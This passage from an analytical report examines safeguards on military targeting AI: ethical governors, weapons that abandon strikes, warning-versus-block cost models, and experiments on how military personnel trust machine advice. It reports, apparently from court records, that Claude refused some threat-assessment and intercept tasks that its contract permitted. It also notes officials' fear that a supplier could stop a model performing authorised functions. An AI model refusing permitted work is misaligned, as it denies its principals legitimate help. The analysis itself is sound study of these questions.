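The governor ran only in simulation, the responsibility advisor was partly implemented, and the override interface remained a concept. To test the advisor, one of the experimenters logged in as a naive user for two missions based on real events, the Taliban funeral and an Apache helicopter attack in which the pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times, which shows that the program retrieved its own text correctly. Arkin and colleagues announced further experiments on whether users comply better with the law when advised, but reported no results.

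The funeral test is also less impressive than it sounds. In the real case, in 2006, the US military had declined to bomb, so the governor reproduced a decision that people had reached without a governor. The design also assumes that the robot can tell who is a combatant, which Arkin and colleagues concede was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They expected better sensors and more data to solve this eventually.

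The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in a finished project. According to the magazine, it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the system.

### Weapons that abandon an ordered strike

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed a much narrower system, which they call minimally-just AI. They think the governor has to assess too much, including proportionality and the rules of engagement, and that such complex logic may itself introduce fatal errors. In their plan, people choose the target through the normal process, and the weapon carries only a short, fixed list of things to avoid: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected locations, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight. If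 the weapon recognises one of these in the target area and nobody expected it there, it abandons the strike and keeps a log for later review.

A weapon that can refuse orders to attack can prevent attacks, but can't start any that people haven't ordered. It also checks the target at the last possible moment, when its information is most recent. Galliott and Scholz want to prevent cases such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train passes. A warning about the train would have to reach someone who could read it and respond in seconds, whereas the bomb could refuse without waiting for a person to respond.

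The weapon reacts only to what is "unexpected", meaning what the staff missed. If they know about a clinic and have judged that an attack on the launcher next door is lawful, the weapon does not overrule them. Hitting something the staff missed comes close to the definition of a mistaken strike, but the weapon can find only what is on its list. The clinic in the truck case has no emblem on its roof, so the weapon would have to recognise an ambulance instead. Galliott and Scholz also suggest programming in the locations of schools and hospitals. At Minab, this would have helped only if those locations came from a source other than the targeting database, which listed the school as a military site.

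The article presents a concept and reports no trial of such a weapon. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, and Galliott and Scholz argue that adding this software to an existing weapon would require a new review. They hope the capability will become a recommended standard.

### Supplier contracts and model refusals

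Companies that supply language models can limit military use through contract terms and model refusals, which news reports tend to confuse. A contract term is a promise by the customer, for instance not to use the model in fully autonomous weapons. It binds people, and the software may not enforce it. In a refusal, the model declines a request. Refusals largely result from training, and a model may refuse a task that the contract allows or perform one that it forbids.

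Both kinds of limit came up in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In September 2025 it demanded the model for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The petition says the company gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

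Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (February 27, 2026) defends the two exceptions on the grounds that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company's chief executive had made a similar case the day before in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, and said that the department had turned down an offer of joint research on reliability. Neither exception covers decision-support software, so the contract terms let the department use Claude in targeting as long as people decided on the strikes.

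In early March the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the department's letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The company sued over both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other.

Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation made under a statute that focuses on adversaries who might sabotage government systems. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's administrative record as "slim". A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says the statute in that case covers "any person"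 able to disrupt or manipulate a technology, so the department did not have to prove malice.

The dispute began with Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses by contract, according to an April order from the appeals court reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). By September the judges were also concerned with the software. Judge Gregory Katsas noted for the majority that Anthropic admits that it encodes restrictions into Claude. He found that the department reasonably feared the company might manipulate the model's design to stop it performing authorised functions, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that a company which openly enforces its own limits does not pose the sort of risk the statute covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court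 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Few details about actual refusals are public. PJ Media reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The site is partisan, and its report at one point attributes the majority opinion to the dissenting judge. Anthropic then developed Claude Gov, a version for national security work. If the account is right, the model was refusing tasks that neither contract exception covered. That would explain why the department had refusals to complain about even though Anthropic wrote in February that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

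Neither kind of limit is a check on a particular strike. The US military says people made the final decisions in the Iran campaign, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied at Minab. A refusal can also remove a safeguard. If a model declines to summarise an intercept because it describes violence, the analyst may miss a line about families living at the target.

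Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

### The arguments over each design

A warning leaves the decision with a commander who knows the mission and has to answer for it, while blocks and refusals take away some of that authority. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department applied this argument to suppliers when he said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News). Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative policy institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical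 system reserves control over lawful uses.

The objection is much weaker against a block that the armed forces write themselves. Commanders already bind their subordinates with rules of engagement, and many of Arkin's constraints are those rules in machine-readable form. A supplier's limit is harder to defend this way, because nobody in the chain of command chose it. The supplier can reply that it may decide what it sells, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The supplier's reply is less convincing once a model is part of a live operation and can't be replaced quickly.

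Errors in the constraints are another problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argues that whether an ordinary object has become a military one depends on subtle cues that do not suit generalised target profiles, and that a person's protected status can change shortly before a strike. A surrender that takes ten seconds is a problem for any encoded rule. Arkin answers that people can at least read, test and correct explicit rules, unlike a neural network's weights. That is a good answer for errors in the rule itself, but it does not address false inputs, such as sensors reporting a clinic as a warehouse. Galliott and Scholz avoid many hard judgements by encoding only what is plainly forbidden, but their approach misses more cases. Either kind of error is less serious in a warning than in a block or refusal, because the reviewer may have information that the software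 lacks.

If a system reliably stops at a red cross, an enemy can also exploit it by painting one on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime, and that staff can use the log to check the site with the Red Cross afterwards. The weapon responds only to what nobody expected, so staff who have exposed the trick can order a second strike knowing the emblem is there. The trick would then stop only one attack per site, but that could still matter a great deal if the store holds missiles due for launch that evening.

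An enemy might instead alter an image so that the software detects an emblem that people cannot see, or misses a real one. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which subtle markings made a neural network classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign. Other researchers repeated the setup with software that first has to find the sign in the scene, and it recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a universal trick is hard to imagine outside the laboratory, but they call for more research. Results from 2017 are also weak evidence that software can withstand today's attacks.

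Another remedy is to make the emblem harder to fake. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a marker that sensors can read at several frequencies, with a signal that is encrypted and authenticated. This marker might protect a field hospital well. But a village clinic may have no transmitter, so a weapon must never treat a missing signal as permission to attack.

Pressure is the main threat to a block that people can override. In a campaign with hundreds of targets a day, releasing blocked strikes may become routine, and the superior who holds the second key may approve whatever the operator sends. Arkin hopes that the effort of overriding and the message sent to the lawyers will deter illegal attacks. That works only if the lawyers have time to read the messages and somebody faces consequences. Removing the override also removes the pressure, but then nobody can correct a mistaken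 block while troops are under fire.

The designs also leave different records of who was responsible. A dismissed warning identifies one person who had the information and went ahead, while an override identifies two. If a block fails to trigger, the officer may use that as an excuse and say the machine had cleared the strike. Arkin's advisor tries to prevent this by having the operator accept responsibility in advance. Arkin and colleagues also hold responsible the people who write the constraints and translate them into code. However, a typed name proves little about what the operator understood. Someone who clicks through 30 screens before a mission may formally accept responsibility without reading any of them.

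### The cost of a flagged strike

A simple model helps show when each design is preferable. Suppose software flags a proposed strike, and let q be the share of flags that are correct, as derived in the previous section. W is the harm from carrying out a mistaken strike, and M is the harm from losing a legitimate one. The heeding rates are h, the probability that a person who receives a warning calls off a mistaken strike, and r, the probability that he or she calls off a legitimate one.

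Without any safeguard, every flagged strike goes ahead. This does harm when the strike is mistaken, so the expected cost is qW. A block that nobody overrides stops every flagged strike and loses the legitimate ones, at a cost of (1 − q)M. A warning can fail in two ways. The reviewer may carry out a mistaken strike, with probability q(1 − h), or call off a legitimate one, with probability (1 − q)r. The expected cost of a warning is therefore

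q(1 − h)W + (1 − q)rM.

In the worked example, q = 18/116, or about 0.155. If a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as losing a legitimate one, we can set W = 10 and M = 1. Reviewers call off a fifth of legitimate strikes, so r = 0.2.

| Design | Expected cost per flagged strike |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.55 |
| Warning, h = 0.3 | 1.26 |
| Block, never overridden | 0.84 |
| Warning, h = 0.6 | 0.79 |

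The warning is better than the block only if reviewers heed it often enough, which with these numbers means h must exceed about 0.56. Even the poorly heeded warning is better than nothing, because it prevents some mistaken strikes and losing a legitimate strike does comparatively little harm.

The ranking also depends on how much worse a mistaken strike is. At h = 0.6, the warning ranks first when W is between about 1.8 and 10.9 times M. Above that range, the block ranks above the warning, and below it, having no safeguard ranks first. At h = 0.3, the range narrows to between 3.6 and 6.2 times M.

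The warning formula also covers a block that officers can override. If they release a share u of the mistaken strikes and a share v of the legitimate ones, the cost is quW + (1 − q)(1 − v)M, which is the warning formula with h = 1 − u and r = 1 − v. If officers judge carefully and release 20 percent of the mistaken strikes and 60 percent of the legitimate ones, the cost is about 0.65, lower than any in the table. If they release 90 percent of both under pressure, it is 1.48, hardly better than no safeguard. In this model, a block and a warning differ only in how often people make each error, so the choice between them depends on which leads to better decisions in practice.

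The effect of this choice also depends on the detector's cut-off. The next table uses the 1,000 proposals from the worked example, 20 of which are mistaken, and includes the mistakes the detector misses. The standard cut-off catches 18 mistakes and wrongly flags 98 legitimate strikes, while the strict one catches 12 and wrongly flags 9.8. In the table, reviewers heed warnings at h = 0.6 and r = 0.2, and nobody overrides a block.

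| Design, per 1,000 proposals | Mistaken strikes carried out | Legitimate strikes lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Warning at the strict cut-off | 12.8 | 2.0 | 130 |
| Block at the standard cut-off | 2 | 98 | 118 |
| Warning at the standard cut-off | 9.2 | 19.6 | 112 |
| Block at the strict cut-off | 8 | 9.8 | 90 |
| Block at the strict cut-off, warning for the remaining standard flags | 4.4 | 27.4 | 71 |

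Blocking works better with a strict cut-off because each false flag stops a legitimate strike. Warnings can have a looser cut-off, since reviewers let most legitimate strikes through. The design with the lowest total in the table blocks the clearest cases and warns about the doubtful ones. But only about 6 percent of those warnings are correct, and reviewers may stop paying attention to them. If h falls to 0.3 for this group, the total rises to about 89, which is almost no improvement over the strict block alone.

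The model assumes that every mistaken strike is equally bad and every legitimate one equally valuable, that a strike is either carried out unchanged or lost for good, and that checking takes no time. In practice, a reviewer may respond to a warning by choosing a smaller weapon or waiting until the truck has left, which avoids most of W without incurring M. The model also assumes that a warning or a block does not change which strikes people propose. An analyst who relies on the block to catch errors may check less carefully and propose more mistaken strikes. The values of h and r are invented, and only experiments with military reviewers could supply real ones.

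Many people will object to W and M themselves. Setting W at 10 and M at 1 means that one mistaken strike on a clinic is acceptable if it prevents the cancellation of more than ten legitimate strikes. The people in the clinic never agreed to that exchange, and the officers who set the ratio do not bear its worst consequences. On a rights-based view, civilians have a right not to be attacked that no military advantage can outweigh.

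A defender of the model can reply that people may die either way, since a launcher that survives may fire on a town the next day. Any choice of cut-off or safeguard also implies some ratio. In the example, a command that prefers the block to a warning with h = 0.6 is acting as if W were at least 10.9 times M, and it is better for the command to know this and have to defend it. This reply justifies using the formula to compare designs before anyone has proposed a strike, but it does not entitle an officer to apply the ratio to the truck at 14:31, because the law forbids a deliberate attack on a protected clinic however much the attack would gain.

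## How military personnel respond to machine advice

A warning prevents a mistaken strike only if the reviewer heeds it, so it matters whether military personnel trust machines too much or too little. Either tendency can help in one case and do harm in another.

In the cost model above, automation bias raises both heeding rates, h and r, because the reviewer defers to correct and false warnings alike. It also adds omission errors, which the model leaves out, because the reviewer may treat the absence of a warning as clearance to strike. Algorithm aversion lowers both rates. A reviewer who distrusts software loses few legitimate strikes to false alarms and is not reassured when it gives no warning, but also dismisses correct warnings.

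A designer wants h high and r low, which requires reviewers who can tell good warnings from bad ones. If the two rates are equal, a command could get the same result by cancelling that share of flagged strikes at random. Experiments are therefore most useful when they report responses to right and wrong advice separately.

Lawyers and ethicists have mostly worried about automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026) objects in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they often assume officers will approve whatever the machine recommends, and rarely have evidence for this. The opposite error, rejecting correct machine advice, has also killed people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian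 airliner, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

### West Point cadets and a friend-or-foe task

The American evidence began with a survey experiment on the public, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published in 2024. They found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. In May 2025 they and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course points, and 236 completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and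 were no older than 25.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the wing's taper, the wingtip's shape and the tail's shape. They practised on five aircraft without time pressure and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, the picture showed enough to determine the correct answer. In the harder rounds, participants could not see one of the three features at all.

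After giving a first answer, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. The message described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. Participants in one of the nine conditions received no recommendation and could not revise their answer.

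This sequence is closer to a warning than most tests of machine advice are, because the person has already committed to an answer when the machine contradicts it. However, the message only labeled the aircraft as friendly or hostile, without any instruction to reconsider, and it often matched the answer the participant had just given.

In the main analysis, which covers the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent for the public (143 of 1,592). A regression in the same paper gives higher rates, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, mainly because it uses only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The advice was wrong about half the time, so leaving out the rounds with correct advice roughly doubles the rates. For cadets, 20 errors in about 258 rounds is 7.8 percent. The remaining difference comes from adjustments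 for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and from participants who did not answer every question.

The higher pair of figures is more useful because it measures how often people go along with a machine when it is wrong. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance. The cadets' figure of 8.3 percent slightly understates how persuasive the machine was, because some cadets had already given the same wrong answer as the algorithm and had no reason to switch.

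On algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public did so in 45.1 percent. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. They also conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to follow correct advice.

The counts do not support so strong a conclusion. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds came with correct advice, the 229 "rejections" amount to nearly nine in ten. Cadets are unlikely to have turned down correct advice that often in a task they could check by eye. The likely cause is the coding. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received the same answer from the AI would count as rejecting the advice.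 The totals suggest that the analysis included such rounds, although the paper says it kept only advice that contradicted the first answer. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds, close to the 516 analyzed. The total for the public also matches all their easy rounds with AI advice.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. It would be more useful to a designer of warnings to know what share of the cadets who first answered wrongly, and were then correctly contradicted by the machine, changed their minds. That share would be the closest thing in the experiment to h.

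It is also uncertain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to military education and training with AI, though they say they cannot prove it. Their explanation is supported by the attention cadets paid to how well tested the source was. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases after advice from a well-tested source and in 4.6 percent after advice from one still in testing, whereas the matched public showed no reliable difference. The ratio between these two figures is more reliable than the figures themselves, because the paper's text and summary table give different overall rates of switching for cadets. Cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits than the public, yet more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

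Against that view, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted errors in the regression. Skill might be a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the matched public identified only 52 percent. With two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept help. Practice scores did not predict errors either, which counts against this explanation, although five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and their surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly.

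### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Approving a strike is a different task from identifying an aircraft, and the experiments that come closest to it are Israeli. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa, appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to its abstract, reproduced by the security technologist Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the team rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

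*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description written at the planning stage, outlines a study in which military personnel would assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts. It does not predict which source they would favor. Personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because AI has limitations and it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for its errors.

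Shereshevsky reports that participants in an experiment were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The result seems to conflict with press reports of Israeli operators approving targets chosen by software in as little as 20 seconds, but participants in an experiment don't face a queue of targets.

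Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap. The abstract reports "strong evidence", but in a sample of 2,015 even a gap of a few percentage points may be statistically reliable. A gap that small would hardly matter to a commander, unlike one of 30 points.

The word "aversion" can also mislead, because it implies that personnel should have followed the machine's advice. A lower approval rate for the machine's proposals shows that the source made a difference, but not which rate was right. More reluctance is reasonable if the software is less reliable than a human analyst, or if nobody has shown the officer that it is as reliable. The personnel may also have trusted the human analysts too much. The finding about automation bias has the same problem, because the comparison can show whether people trust a machine more than a colleague, but not whether they approve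 too many strikes from both.

Closing the gap in approval between human and software proposals does not necessarily improve decisions either. In an invented example, personnel approve 75 of 100 strikes proposed by human analysts but only 60 of 100 proposed by the software, and 20 of the software's proposals are mistaken. Extra detail then raises approval of the software's proposals to 75. The table shows two ways this could happen.

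| The software's 100 proposals | Approved in total | Legitimate strikes approved (of 80) | Mistaken strikes approved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra detail | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| With detail, and reviewers trust everything more | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| With detail, and reviewers judge each case better | 75 | 72 | 3 |

The gap closes in both cases, but three more mistaken strikes go ahead in one case and nine fewer in the other. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to include strikes they know to be mistaken and count how many of those strikes people approve.

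According to the abstract, the explanatory features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". A commenter on Schneier's post describes the additional detail as three points of source data. In the truck case, such data could expose the error if one point was the image's date and it showed that the image was older than the clinic. If the three points were the truck's length, tarpaulin and route, they would make the label "rocket launcher" more convincing without making it more likely to be true. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

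The same reader reports that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and those who felt vengeful towards the adversary. This is a second-hand summary of the paper's tables, so it deserves less weight than the abstract. If it is accurate, two officers with the same file and the same on-screen message could decide differently for reasons unrelated to the file or the message.

The hardest question in applying this study to warnings is whether officers were reluctant because they distrusted the software or because they were cautious about killing. The software supported an attack, so either motive would lead to fewer approvals. If the software instead warns against a strike, officers who distrust software in general will dismiss the warning and proceed, but those who hesitated because they did not want to kill civilians on thin evidence will probably welcome a reason to wait. The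 reluctance grew with collateral damage, which suggests that caution played some part, but people may also trust machines less when more lives are at stake. An experiment could separate the motives by having the software sometimes advise against a strike that a human analyst had proposed.

### Australian cadets and labels on a video

In the Australian experiment, participants had to decide whether to fire, and the researchers knew the right answer in every case. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports on 81 trainee officers from the army, navy and air force, most of them in their third year at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Only four said they had combat experience. Each participant played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues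 on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so being armed did not by itself identify someone as an enemy. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Every participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and clicked to shoot or let the clip play to the end. In half the clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the others, a stranger walked past a colleague with a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of vision software, and some had none. After each clip, participants rated their decision and the effect of any labels.

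In the first of two rounds, 54 participants saw clear video, and the labels had no measurable effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 people. The labels still had no statistically significant effect. With clear video, participants decided correctly in 78.6 percent of clips with correct labels, 78.2 percent with no labels and 75.9 percent with incorrect labels. With blurred video, they did best with incorrect labels (72.2 percent), followed by correct labels (69.4 percent) and no labels (66.7 percent), an order that suggests the differences were due to chance. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these percentages to the cabin clips alone, but the averages exactly match the overall rates for each round.

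Most errors involved the camera, which had an unusual shape. When the video was clear, the person wore military clothing and the labels were incorrect, the researchers' model gives a 93.7 percent chance of a correct decision if the person held a rifle and 32.1 percent if the person held a camera. Under those conditions, about two thirds of participants would have shot someone holding a camera.

That conflicts with the researchers' interpretation. They report that participants were correct 96.1 percent of the time when the right action was to hold fire and 68.9 percent when it was to shoot, and they take this as a sign of hesitation to shoot. But the percentages fit the other results only if they describe what participants chose to do, meaning that 96.1 percent of their decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 percent of their shots were. On this reading, nearly a third of the shots were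 at people holding a camera or a phone. The cadets were too ready to shoot, which is the kind of error an advisory warning is meant to prevent.

A correct label may still prevent such errors. The statistical models estimate a single effect of labels for armed and unarmed strangers together, so they may miss a benefit limited to the stranger with the camera. The samples were also small, particularly in the blurred round. In that round, the model for the cabin clips puts the chance of correctly shooting the rifleman at 87.3 percent with an incorrect label and 69.6 percent without a label, yet the difference was not statistically significant. The study could therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter, and an earlier pilot study by the same group had suggested that labels do influence decisions.

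Dobos and colleagues offer two main explanations for the result. They told the cadets before the clips began that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also prefer their own eyes, which they have relied on all their lives, to an unfamiliar system whose workings they can't inspect. The ratings support the second explanation, since participants felt sure of their decisions with every type of label, usually even when they had shot the wrong person.

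Many participants said that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, and that later correct labels did not change their minds. They had little reason to trust the labels again, since half of the 24 clips were labelled incorrectly. Labels that are wrong half the time on a question with two answers provide no information, so ignoring them was sensible and not a case of algorithm aversion.

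More cadets reported using the labels when the video was blurred. With clear video, 51.8 percent said that correct labels had not affected their decision, but far fewer said so in the blurred round. In that round, 37.7 percent said that correct labels had helped, and 45.2 percent said that incorrect labels had hurt. But 22.1 percent said that incorrect labels had helped them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that these cadets had misread the scene themselves and welcomed a label that agreed with them. If so, a reviewer's report that a warning was useful is poor evidence that the warning was correct.

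### Reasons for the different results

| Study | Participants | What the machine provided | How often it was right | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, compared with 702 members of the public | An identification, after the participant's first answer | About half the time | With wrong advice, cadets followed it in 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2% |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence in support of a strike | Not stated in the abstract | Lower approval than for human analysts, until participants received more detail |
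| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Labels on video | About half the time | No significant effect of labels |

The studies overlap only in that the Israeli and West Point experiments both varied whether advice came from a machine or a person. The Israeli participants responded differently to the two, but among the West Point cadets the difference was small and statistically unreliable. Different stakes may explain this, since the Israeli participants were deciding on strikes that would kill people nearby, while cadets who misidentified an aircraft only gave a wrong answer. The West Point messages also stated how well tested the source was, and people with that information may have less need to judge a source by whether it is human.

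The studies also differed in how well participants could check the machine's output. The Australians had the video, and the West Point cadets had a guide to the features and, in the easier rounds, a picture that showed all of them. Both groups mostly relied on what they saw. Someone assessing an intelligence report usually can't see the target and has to judge the source. This would explain why more detail mattered in the Israeli study, since it gave participants something to assess besides the source.

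Results from civilian participants fit this explanation. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people distinguish enemy combatants from civilians with advice from a robot, under conditions made deliberately uncertain. They found that participants trusted the robot too much, and in the first experiment it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. Real targeting is probably closer to these conditions than to the clear Australian clips, since the lane outside the town is hazy and the patients are indoors.

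The machine's reliability also matters. Both groups of cadets worked with a system that was wrong about half the time, which no armed force would knowingly field. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen software assess 200 files correctly is therefore more likely to accept its next mistake than a cadet who has just seen a system mislabel a camera as a rifle. The low error rates at West Point may not carry over to a reliable system that has been in service for a year.

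The experiments weaken the claim that military personnel will approve whatever a machine recommends, but they do not show that a staff working through a campaign would resist its advice. Automation bias was less likely in the cadets' experiment because they had few decisions to make, could mostly check the evidence, and saw the machine make frequent mistakes. The evidence for aversion to machine advice is even weaker, because the West Point figure probably includes people who agreed with the machine and the Israeli result does not show that the machine deserved more trust.

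### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments included an advisory warning that prompts a person to reconsider. The machine only identified an aircraft, labelled an object or supplied intelligence for a strike. A request to reconsider might work better than a label because it interrupts the task and gives a reason. It might also work worse, since an officer who has already approved a strike may take it as criticism. Kahn and colleagues came closest by presenting the advice after a first answer, but their participants only had to change an answer on a screen, not withdraw an order.

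Experiments with military personnel have also not yet measured how common omission errors are. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their decisions. In the Australian clips without labels, the software appeared to be switched off, so the gunner could infer nothing from a missing label. A better test would label nearly everything in the scene and leave out one civilian. If gunners shot that person more often than they did with no labels at all, they would be treating the missing label as clearance to shoot. Unnamed officials described this error in the Minab case.

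The cadets' tasks were all too short to tire them. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20, with video so slow that several participants complained of a lack of urgency. Reviewers in a campaign use the same software for weeks, and their trust could rise or fall over that time. The Australians lost faith in the labels after a single error, but errors in a more accurate system might be so rare that people stop checking long before they see one. A short session cannot show which of these happens, and it cannot reproduce the alert fatigue that hospital staff develop.

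Combat also differs from laboratory experiments in other ways. Participants' decisions in a laboratory kill nobody, and no commander is waiting for their answer. Participants also know that researchers are watching them and may take more care. Several people are usually involved in a strike decision, but these participants decided alone. An armed force could also cause overreliance if its procedures required staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted. Kahn and colleagues point out that this would be an organisational failure rather than operator bias, and they suggest studying it with teams. They also want tests with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who are more likely than cadets to be reviewing targets.

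An experiment could measure h and r. Researchers would give military reviewers a series of target files, a few of them containing a protected site that is easy to overlook, and ask them to decide whether to approve each strike. A warning, either correct or false, would then appear for some of the files, and the reviewers could change their decisions. How often they cancelled a strike after a correct warning would give h, and how often they did so after a false one would give r. Mistaken strikes that went ahead without a warning would show what people miss when the software doesn't flag a file, provided that another group reviewed the same files without the software.

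Responses to correct warnings are hard to study mainly because mistaken strikes should be rare. At the rates in the worked example, 1,000 proposals produce only 18 correct warnings, so researchers would need more than 5,500 proposals to observe 100 responses to a correct one. If each reviewer handled 50 files, that would take over 110 officers. Researchers could save time by putting a mistaken strike in half the files, but then half of all legitimate-looking proposals would involve a hidden clinic or school, and reviewers would soon learn to expect one.

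## Ways of prompting a second judgement

Because a reviewer can click past a correct warning, designers may want to require an extra step. They can have the reviewer wait, write something down, respond to an objection, or commit to a view before the machine's label appears. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing because they interrupt a quick, habitual decision and make the person think about the evidence. Unlike a block, these methods let the strike go ahead without anyone else's permission once the reviewer has completed the step.

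An invented case helps to compare the designs. At 21:40 a drone's thermal camera films a person digging beside a road that a supply convoy will use at 22:30. Software labels the scene a probable roadside bomb, with 78 percent confidence, and recommends a strike. The reviewer does not know that the person is a farmer clearing a blocked irrigation ditch, who works at night because his turn for the water comes then.

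### Answering first and waiting

One option is to have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the machine's. The reviewer watches the video without a label and enters what the person seems to be doing and how certain the judgement is, such as "farm work, fairly certain". The label then appears, and the reviewer can keep the answer or change it. This should counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who has already read "roadside bomb" may take any dark shape near the hole for a bomb. Answering first requires the reviewer to study the picture, and a disagreement with the software is then a reason to look again. The protection is incomplete, because the reviewer knows that the software picked out this person for some reason. People may also defend a first answer because they gave it.

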